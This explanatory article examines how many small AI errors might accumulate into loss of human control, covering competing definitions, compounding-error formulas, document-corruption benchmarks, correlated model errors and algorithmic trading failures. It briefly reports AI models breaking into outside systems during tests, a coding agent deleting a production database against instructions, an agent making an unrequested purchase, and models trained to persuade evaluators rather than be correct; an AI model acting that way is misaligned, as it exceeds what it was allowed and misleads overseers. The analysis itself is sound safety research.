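# Loss of control through the slow accumulation of AI errors

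## What slow, incremental failure means

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), incremental failure is harm that builds up from many small errors, none of which would be a disaster alone. A small example is an app Starbucks announced in September 2025 to count milk, syrups and other drink ingredients automatically, so that shops could keep track of shortages. The company dropped it nine months after deployment, following reports of inaccuracies, according to Fortune (2026). A single miscount of milk would be too minor to make the news, but an app that keeps miscounting causes small losses every day, so there is no single date on which the harm happens.

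Better-known AI accidents happen on identifiable dates. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). A break-in has a specific time and target, so investigators know where to start. With an incremental failure, someone has to add up the errors before there is anything to investigate.

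Some writers think slow failures could damage a whole society. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that many smaller disruptions could weaken institutions until a modest shock brings them down. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world that gradually hands its affairs to systems pursuing easily measured goals. Arguments like these rest on several claims, each of which needs separate evidence.

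### Three claims

The idea of slow, incremental failure combines three claims. The first is that the harm adds up, with errors building up in one direction instead of cancelling out or staying trivial. The second is that nobody who could act on the harm notices it. The third is that people lose the ability to correct it. Only the third is about loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems.

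The three can easily occur separately. A utility company's billing software might round every bill up by a few cents. The harm would add up unnoticed for years, yet a programmer could fix the error in an afternoon. A benefits office might know that its software misjudges one claim in fifty but have mostly lost the ability to correct the harm, because it long ago dismissed the caseworkers who could do the job instead. At Starbucks, people noticed the errors and the company withdrew the tool, so whatever the miscounts cost, nobody lost control of anything for long.

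### What counts as loss of control

Sources disagree about how severe and how lasting a failure must be to count as loss of control. The two most widely backed definitions differ on this. One is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the Code as a voluntary framework that model makers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. This definition does not require the loss to be permanent.

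The other definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a scientific review that some 30 governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. It requires that one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required instead that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The change matters a good deal for slow failure. A government that could return to human caseworkers only by spending years and a fortune still has a clear path back, so its situation might not meet the 2025 definition, but it could meet the 2026 one because of the cost.

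Other definitions are looser still. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions, which, read literally, might cover a lot of ordinary software.

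In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to look beyond wording to the scenarios people have in mind when they discuss loss of control. They read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. Forty of the scenarios fitted at least one of four governance definitions, and 12 of those were concrete enough to estimate a monetary cost. They rated these 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the system from doing more and by halting the damage already under way.

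From this they drew a scale of three degrees:

| Degree | Harm | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | Impossible |

A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. A 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. All 12 scenarios are far above this threshold, with the least damaging at around $30 billion. Eight count as bounded and four end in extinction.

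Real mishaps so far fall at the bottom of the scale. Stix and colleagues class two of them as deviations: a coding system wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Read literally, the EU definition would cover both, since nobody could "reliably direct" either system. Stix and colleagues reject that reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Apollo Research's summary adds a practical reason to distinguish the degrees, which is that confusing them can lead people to overreact to minor failures and prepare poorly for serious ones.

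### Whether a thousand deviations can count

Suppose that a system makes a thousand mistakes costing $1 million each. Stix and colleagues score damage on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Each mistake scores about 41. Together the thousand cost $1 billion and score 61, just under the threshold of 62, which corresponds to $1.4 billion. Another 400 such mistakes would reach it. Small deviations can therefore count if someone treats them as one event. But the threshold was designed for hurricanes and cyberattacks. It has no rule for adding up mistakes made in different places over several years, and Stix and colleagues do not supply one. Crossing the threshold also would not prove a loss of control, since people could suffer losses that large and still be able to switch the system off whenever they chose.

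The scale also has difficulty with slow harm because of how it measures persistence. The scenarios in the literature include little information about persistence that anyone could convert into dollars, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore gets equal scores on the two axes, and the graph cannot show a harm that is mild at any given moment but nearly impossible to stop. Such harms are at least conceivable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that scenarios in which nobody can regain control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, although they would probably lock in a less than ideal future indefinitely.

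The EU's rules have a similar bias towards single events. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a company that reports a serious incident gives its start and end dates, the victims and the chain of events. The Code calls for a report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days for a death. Wrong stock counts would never qualify, however many there were. Some provisions suit slow harm better. Reports should include patterns that emerge from monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses, and the Code lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. But it defines a near miss by the serious incident that almost happened. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which excludes most of the narrow software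 that counts stock or scores insurance claims.

The closest concept to slow, incremental failure in official writing is "passive" loss of control. The House of Lords Library, the research service of the upper house of the UK parliament, describes this as people ceasing to exercise proper oversight. They may trust automated decisions too much, find them too fast and opaque to check, or face competitors who automate more than anyone can supervise. In "active" loss of control, the AI systems themselves undermine oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the active kind and covers the passive kind only in a footnote and part of a chapter on human autonomy. That chapter says individual disruptions could accumulate across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold, but it calls this "highly speculative" and notes that there are no methods yet for measuring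 the aggregate effect.

Others leave out the slow route. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment, the gradual loss of people's influence over their own societies, because of its uncertain nature. They do concede that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control was lost, and that some deviations may turn out to have been early warnings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* accepts that an AI system could slip out of control merely by being unpredictable, but reviews evidence only on systems that seek power. Though these limits are reasonable for any one study, together they mean that evidence about slow loss of control is scarce partly because few people are looking for it.

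By contrast, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control broadly enough to include slow failure. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore have more or less control, and any claim about it must specify who has it and at what level. The paper concludes that people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. Specifying the level is useful because a shop manager may lose control of the milk count while head office keeps control over whether to use the app at all. The drawback of such a wide definition is that many failed projects count as some loss of control, so the term no longer distinguishes the cases that nobody can reverse.

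### Older ideas from accident research

The idea that disasters develop slowly long predates concern about AI. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official accident inquiries and argued, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), that large accidents usually have an incubation period. During this period, people overlook or misread a growing number of warning signs that contradict their beliefs about the danger. Then a triggering event makes the pattern obvious. One of Turner's cases was the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Local officials had written to the coal board about the heap years earlier.

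Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, offered a different explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow held that some systems have so many interacting parts, and so little slack between them, that small faults will eventually combine in a way no operator could have foreseen. In his view, better operators do not solve this problem, because it comes from the design of the whole system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control and warns that the controls in a working system tend to erode over time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies her methods to AI.

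Turner's incubation period is the closest match to incremental failure, but Turner worked backwards from disasters. At Aberfan, the disaster forced an inquiry. A slow AI failure may never have a precipitating event that obliges anyone to investigate.

### Basic terms

A system's error rate is the share of its decisions or outputs that are wrong. If a grocery shop counts its stock by camera, and the camera miscounts three shelves in every hundred, its error rate is 3%. To measure this, the shop needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which someone can check a decision. A clerk can get it by counting cartons by hand. Sometimes the ground truth never becomes available, as when a bank turns down a loan and so never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

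A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what people want. The shop wants drinkable milk, but the camera counts cartons, so a carton of sour milk counts as much as a fresh one. AI training has the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

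Drift is a gradual change in a system's accuracy caused by changes in the world, the data or the system. If the dairy redesigns its cartons, the camera's error rate may rise gradually from 3% to 10% even though nobody has touched the software. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's output changes the data or conditions it later works from. If the software predicts weak demand for a cheese, the shop orders less of it and the shelf is often empty. Sales then fall, so the next prediction is even lower.

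### The steps the argument needs

A miscounted shelf can lead to a loss of control only through several steps, and the argument fails if any one of them doesn't happen. At Starbucks, the third step failed when the inaccuracies became known and the company retired the app.

1. AI systems make errors across a very large number of decisions.
2. The errors add up, because they lean the same way, have a common cause or feed back into later decisions.
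3. The people who could act do not see the total, either because they lack the ground truth or because they have stopped checking.
4. In the meantime institutions come to depend on the systems and lose the staff, skills or records they would need to manage without them.
5. When somebody does see the harm, correcting it has become extremely costly or impossible.

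## How small errors add up

Small errors can grow into a large harm when there are many of them, when they occur in a chain of dependent steps, when they tend to occur together, or when they feed back into later work. Each case has a simple formula, and this section covers them separately because a system that is safe according to one formula can be dangerous according to another.

### Volume

If a system makes N decisions and gets a share p of them wrong, the expected number of errors is

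errors = N × p.

At an error rate of 1%, a clerk who decides 2,000 cases a year makes about 20 errors. Software with the same error rate that decides 2 million cases a year makes about 20,000.

The number of errors is only a rough guide to the harm, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a shop's camera is off by one carton on each of 10,000 counts. If each count is equally likely to be too high or too low, the total will typically be off by about 100 cartons, because the sum of random errors grows only with the square root of their number. If every count is too low, the total will be off by 10,000. Errors that cancel in the total can still harm the people affected. If a benefits office overpays one family by $500 and underpays another by $500, its total spending is correct, but the second family is still $500 short.

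### Chains of steps

Some work consists of many steps that must all go right. If each step fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

success = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. It would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step to succeed nine times out of ten. These figures assume that a single error ruins the task and that nobody repairs it. If a checker caught and fixed 90% of the errors as they happened, the 99% system would also succeed about nine times out of ten, so a good check can help as much as a tenfold cut in the system's own error rate.

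Language models seem to roughly follow this formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of several account balances, and varied the number of steps. The formula fit the results better than two alternative curves in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. In the hardest task, the model had to follow a hidden trail in which each stop revealed the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the trail had two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16.

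Those scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 trials. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks. Two other findings may stay true for longer than the scores. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and a model that had made one mistake rarely recovered, so the real decline was steeper than a constant p would give. Mittal also found that the decline came from the number of steps rather than the amount of text the model had to read. Trimming the earlier text, which companies often do to save money, made performance worse.

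### Twenty edits to a document

The most detailed measurement of accumulating errors in office work is a test called DELEGATE-52. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses it to examine what happens to a document when people repeatedly hand it to a language model without checking the results. Normally this would require a correct version of every edited document for comparison, but the three Microsoft researchers avoided that by asking the model to reverse each edit. In one case, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

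The researchers prepared 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each run consisted of ten edits and ten reversals, or 20 interactions. A program written for each field then compared the content of the result with that of the original. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs no points, but changing it to 800 g costs a lot. The researchers ran the test on 19 models, and these are the scores of six of them, where 100 means that the document survived intact:

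| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed most of the difference between them. Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept it essentially intact, with an average loss under 1%. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

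Long documents and irrelevant files in the same folder made the losses worse, and both effects grew during a run. The final scores of four GPT models fell by another 6 points on average when the models could use tools to read and write files and run code.

A 25% loss over 20 interactions averages about 1.4% per interaction, since 0.986²⁰ is roughly 0.75, but the errors were sparse and severe. About 80% of the damage came from single rounds of edit and reversal that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. Between these large failures, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 interactions without such a failure in 62% of its runs. The averages look smooth only because they combine hundreds of runs that went wrong at different moments.

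The damage also slowed over time. If GPT 5.4 had continued at the rate of its first 20 interactions, it would have preserved about a fifth of the content after 100 interactions. Instead it preserved 59%, perhaps partly because the longer runs repeated the same edits.

For the owner of one document, then, the harm is more like a sudden accident than a gradual decline. It builds up gradually for a company that hands over thousands of documents a month and gets a small share of them back badly damaged. The damage may also be hard to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced mistakes, and an accountant is more likely to notice a missing page than a changed amount.

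Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It measures whether content survives, not whether the user's task got done or the user was satisfied. The test also used basic tools, whereas commercial products often add verification and human oversight. Microsoft sells such products and has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair because the test shows what happens when people check little of the work. The method also cannot distinguish a mistake in an edit from a mistake in its reversal, and undoing one's own edits is not typical office work.

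Newer models would probably do better. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT 4o in the table and scored almost five times as high. There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the paper appeared in April 2026. *DocOps* (July 2026), a different test of document editing, found that agents often made edits that looked right locally but lost track of the document as a whole. For example, they edited individual pages of a PDF but left outdated or misplaced pages in the final file.

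### Errors that occur together

The errors discussed so far have mostly been independent, like coin tosses. In practice, errors often have a common cause. If software misreads a new version of an application form, it will make the same mistake for everyone who uses that version.

This does not change the expected number of errors, which is still N × p. It changes how bad a bad month can be. Let r be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the error count, and its correlation with each of the other N − 1 decisions contributes another r × p(1 − p). Adding these up over all N decisions gives

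variance = N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) r].

An office that makes 10,000 decisions a month at an error rate of 1% expects 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 10, so almost every month will have between 70 and 130 errors. If r is 0.01 instead, the term in brackets rises from 1 to about 101, and the standard deviation rises to about 100. Nobody looking at pairs of cases would notice a correlation of 0.01, yet it makes months with 300 errors a normal part of the work. Handling more cases does not smooth this out. As N grows, the fluctuations in independent errors shrink relative to the total, but with these correlated errors they stay about as large as the average.

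The evidence suggests that using several models from different companies protects against accumulating errors less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, models will share a larger proportion of their mistakes as they improve, though they will make fewer.

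Shared mistakes weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of averaging. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging rough numerical estimates from up to 15 small models reduced their errors by a factor of between 1.0 and 1.65. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced them by a factor of about 3 to 4.

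Models may all fail together more often than the correlation between pairs would suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in one group of leading systems failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Two models can disagree usefully on most questions and still fail together on the hardest ones. Some of these joint failures may be due to errors in the test, though. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which nearly all of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, and found that the question or the answer key was sometimes flawed.

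Studies also disagree about particular pairs of models. According to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but those of Claude and Gemini were nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.12. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts on 568 questions, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. A company that chooses two models because their errors are independent on one kind of work therefore can't assume the same will be true on another.

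These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they describe different models answering the same question, while r describes different cases in the same office. To estimate r, the office would need a large sample of its own cases for which it knows the right answers, collected over many months so that it includes some bad months.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Monoculture is a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can also make the overall result worse in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

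In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two mediocre. A recruiter puts the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 65%, 22% and 13%.

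If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so the excellent candidate gets a job 87% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the excellent candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm's recruiter independently assesses the two remaining candidates and picks the excellent one 72.5% of the time. (This recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time and second 25% of the time, and in half of the latter cases the candidate ranked above them has already taken the other job.) In total, the excellent candidate gets a job 89% of the time.

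The two firms therefore do better overall with the less accurate recruiters, because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake. But neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter. When both use recruiters, each gets the excellent candidate 44.5% of the time. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 47.7%. If both switch, each has a 43.5% chance, and a firm that went back to a recruiter on its own would have only 42.7%. So both firms end up using the algorithm, although each would have a better chance if both used recruiters.

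Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that such a case exists however accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list, which makes a fresh ranking valuable. Second, a firm hiring after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate, since the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

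The theorem does not imply that the loss is large. In the example it is two percentage points, and there would be no loss if the algorithm were much better than the recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concluded that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves open how large the loss could be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model.

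Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this increase would occur even without errors, because the firms were all filling the same job and 20 flawless recruiters would all reject the same 75% of applicants. The danger is that the models also share mistakes, so an applicant underrated by one firm's model will often be underrated by the next firm's too. Financial markets have a related problem when traders with similar models all sell at once.

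### Errors that feed back

In a feedback loop, today's errors help to produce tomorrow's. A model may read its own earlier notes, for example, or a company may train its next model on records that the last one wrote. The simplest description is

errors next month = a × errors this month + b,

where b is the number of fresh errors each month and a is the number of errors that each existing one leads to a month later, including itself if nobody has fixed it. If a is below 1, old errors die out and the total levels off at b / (1 − a). If a is above 1, the total grows faster and faster until something stops it.

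A modest decline in checking can turn a stable number of errors into a growing one. Suppose a customer database gains 100 new errors a month. The software also copies details from old entries into new ones, so each wrong record produces another within the month. Staff then find and fix 60% of the wrong records. Each error has become two, of which 0.8 survive on average, so the total settles at about 500. If the staff get busier and fix only 45%, each error leaves 1.1 behind, and the total grows from 500 to almost 14,000 in two years, even though the software has not changed.

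There is good evidence that AI systems pass on errors from their own records. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models from six providers relied on stored notes. Deliberately corrupting the notes lowered the models' scores by 18 to 32 percentage points. Out-of-date notes lowered scores the most, by 32 to 58 points. In DELEGATE-52, some later edits became impossible because an earlier error had removed the material they needed.

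But these experiments show only that a is above zero. To show that it is above 1, researchers would have to follow a system through several rounds and count how many new errors each old one causes. DELEGATE-52 followed its models for many rounds and found that the damage slowed down. Hospital staff can also be part of the loop. When doctors act on a prediction, they change the data that the next prediction model learns from.

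### People make errors too

Errors by AI systems do not add to a world that was free of them. Clerks misread forms and doctors miss diagnoses, so what matters is the net change:

change in errors = (N × p for the AI system) − (N × p for the people it replaces).

If software takes over decisions that people used to make, makes fewer errors than they did, and its errors are similar in kind to theirs, the argument about accumulating harm fails. This must often be the case, and counting only the software's errors would hide it.

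A lower error rate can still produce more errors if the number of decisions grows. Suppose that an office's clerks decide 10,000 cases a month with an error rate of 3%, which gives 300 errors. Software with an error rate of 1% is so cheap that the office starts to review 50,000 cases a month, and it now makes 500 errors. The 200 additional errors may be acceptable if the extra 40,000 decisions get payments to people who would otherwise have waited for months, but probably not if they are fraud checks on people whom nobody had reason to suspect.

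The total cost of errors can also rise because each one costs more, even if there are fewer of them. If the clerks' 300 errors cost $50 each, they add up to $15,000. If the software makes only 100 errors on the same 10,000 cases, but each costs $500, the total is $50,000. The sparse, severe failures in DELEGATE-52 suggest that this can happen in practice. The direction of the errors matters too, because the clerks' mistakes may partly cancel out while the software's all lean the same way.

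Software can make fewer errors than people on average and still have a worse worst case. In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 cases a month, clerks who err independently at a rate of 3% make 300 errors a month on average, with a standard deviation of 17, and will practically never make 400. The software averages only 100. But if its errors have a correlation of 0.01 and its monthly error rate follows a beta distribution, as statisticians usually assume, it will make more than 400 errors in roughly one month out of 50. An office with enough staff to redo 400 cases a month could therefore keep up with the clerks' errors, but every few years the software would make more errors than the staff could correct.

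This comparison assumes that the clerks' errors are independent, which is not entirely true. The clerks work from the same manual, and the same trainer may have taught them the same mistake. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.01, their standard deviation would be about 170, and the software would be better both on average and in the worst months. The argument that AI makes the worst case worse therefore depends on AI errors being more correlated than human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers some evidence that they are. The forecasting errors of its three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human figures come from an earlier study, so the people and the models answered different questions.

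Direct comparisons between AI and people on ordinary office work are harder to find. The main DELEGATE-52 experiment included no people, and someone who had to split and merge a ledger by hand ten times would surely make mistakes too. Without knowing how many, nobody can say whether a 25% loss is worse than the loss from human work. An office that wants to know the net effect of its own software has to measure its clerks' errors before replacing them.

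## Trading and pricing algorithms

Financial markets automated most of their routine decisions earlier than almost any other field. Algorithms handled 92% of US stock trading by volume in 2019, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). Most of this software follows fixed rules and would hardly count as AI today, so its failures are only indirect evidence about AI systems. But markets record orders and trades in such detail that researchers can count small errors and sometimes calculate their cost, which is rare in other fields.

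Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares. Its broker's software splits the order into small pieces and sends them to one or more exchanges. Each exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, and its computer matches each new order with the best offer on the list. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready to both buy and sell. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell one at $10.02. The difference, called the spread, compensates it for the risk that the price moves while it holds the share. A market is liquid if it has enough offers for a large order to go through without moving the price much.

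### Two sudden failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated this "flash crash" for almost five months. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their joint report.

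The trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when an investment company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index, and selling them protects a fund against a fall in share prices. The company's software was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

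The software's rule treated trading volume as a sign of liquidity, which proved unreliable. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume led the software to sell faster, although few investors wanted to buy and keep the contracts. The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

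By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some sell orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", the token prices that market makers post to meet a duty to quote at all times, so a few shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, fell by 36%. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, pointed out in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that nobody in the market had come up with $25 million to buy its shares at a 23% discount.

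The official account has critics. Waddell & Reed, the company widely named as the seller, said its contracts were only about 1% of that day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. High-frequency traders do not seem to have malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analysed every regular E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that these traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as before. The market's short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

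The causes of Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012 dated back to 2003. Knight was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. That day, its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything switched it on, which did not happen until 2012.

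In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused that function's switch. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, so nobody noticed the omission. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

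When trading began, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of trades in 154 stocks. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to produce the same error. Knight, which had by then merged with a competitor, later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Both failures had a slow phase. Knight's closely resembles the incubation period that Barry Turner found before industrial disasters, including the missed warnings. In a smaller accident in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk used leftover test data to set real prices. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its systems could stop erroneous orders in general. In the flash crash, the slow phase took only hours. Offers to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000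 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40. But Berman explained that the offers traders could see, those close to the current price, stayed stable for most of the day.

In both cases, however, the harm came suddenly after the danger had built up gradually. From 2005 to 2012, the flaw in Power Peg cost Knight nothing, so even a careful count of the firm's errors would not have revealed it. The two cases are therefore poor evidence that harm from small errors adds up, but better evidence that people can overlook warnings for a long time. Neither was a lasting loss of control, since Knight stopped its software within an hour and most share prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

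### Price spikes too fast for people

Much smaller crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that markets behave differently when prices change faster than people can intervene. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and consisted of at least ten steps in the same direction. An early version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 such events, or more than ten per trading day.

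The early version suggests that these events happen because fast algorithms have to be simple. In its model, N traders choose among strategies based on the last m price movements, which gives 2ᵐ⁺¹ strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, the traders spread out, and the typical price swing grows with the square root of N. If there are fewer, traders crowd into the same strategies and buy or sell together, so swings grow in proportion to N, as with correlated errors. The researchers also found that crash sizes followed a different statistical pattern once they included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds. A chess grandmaster takes about that long to realise that her king is in checkmate, so the researchers took the change as evidence that algorithms alone cause the fastest events.

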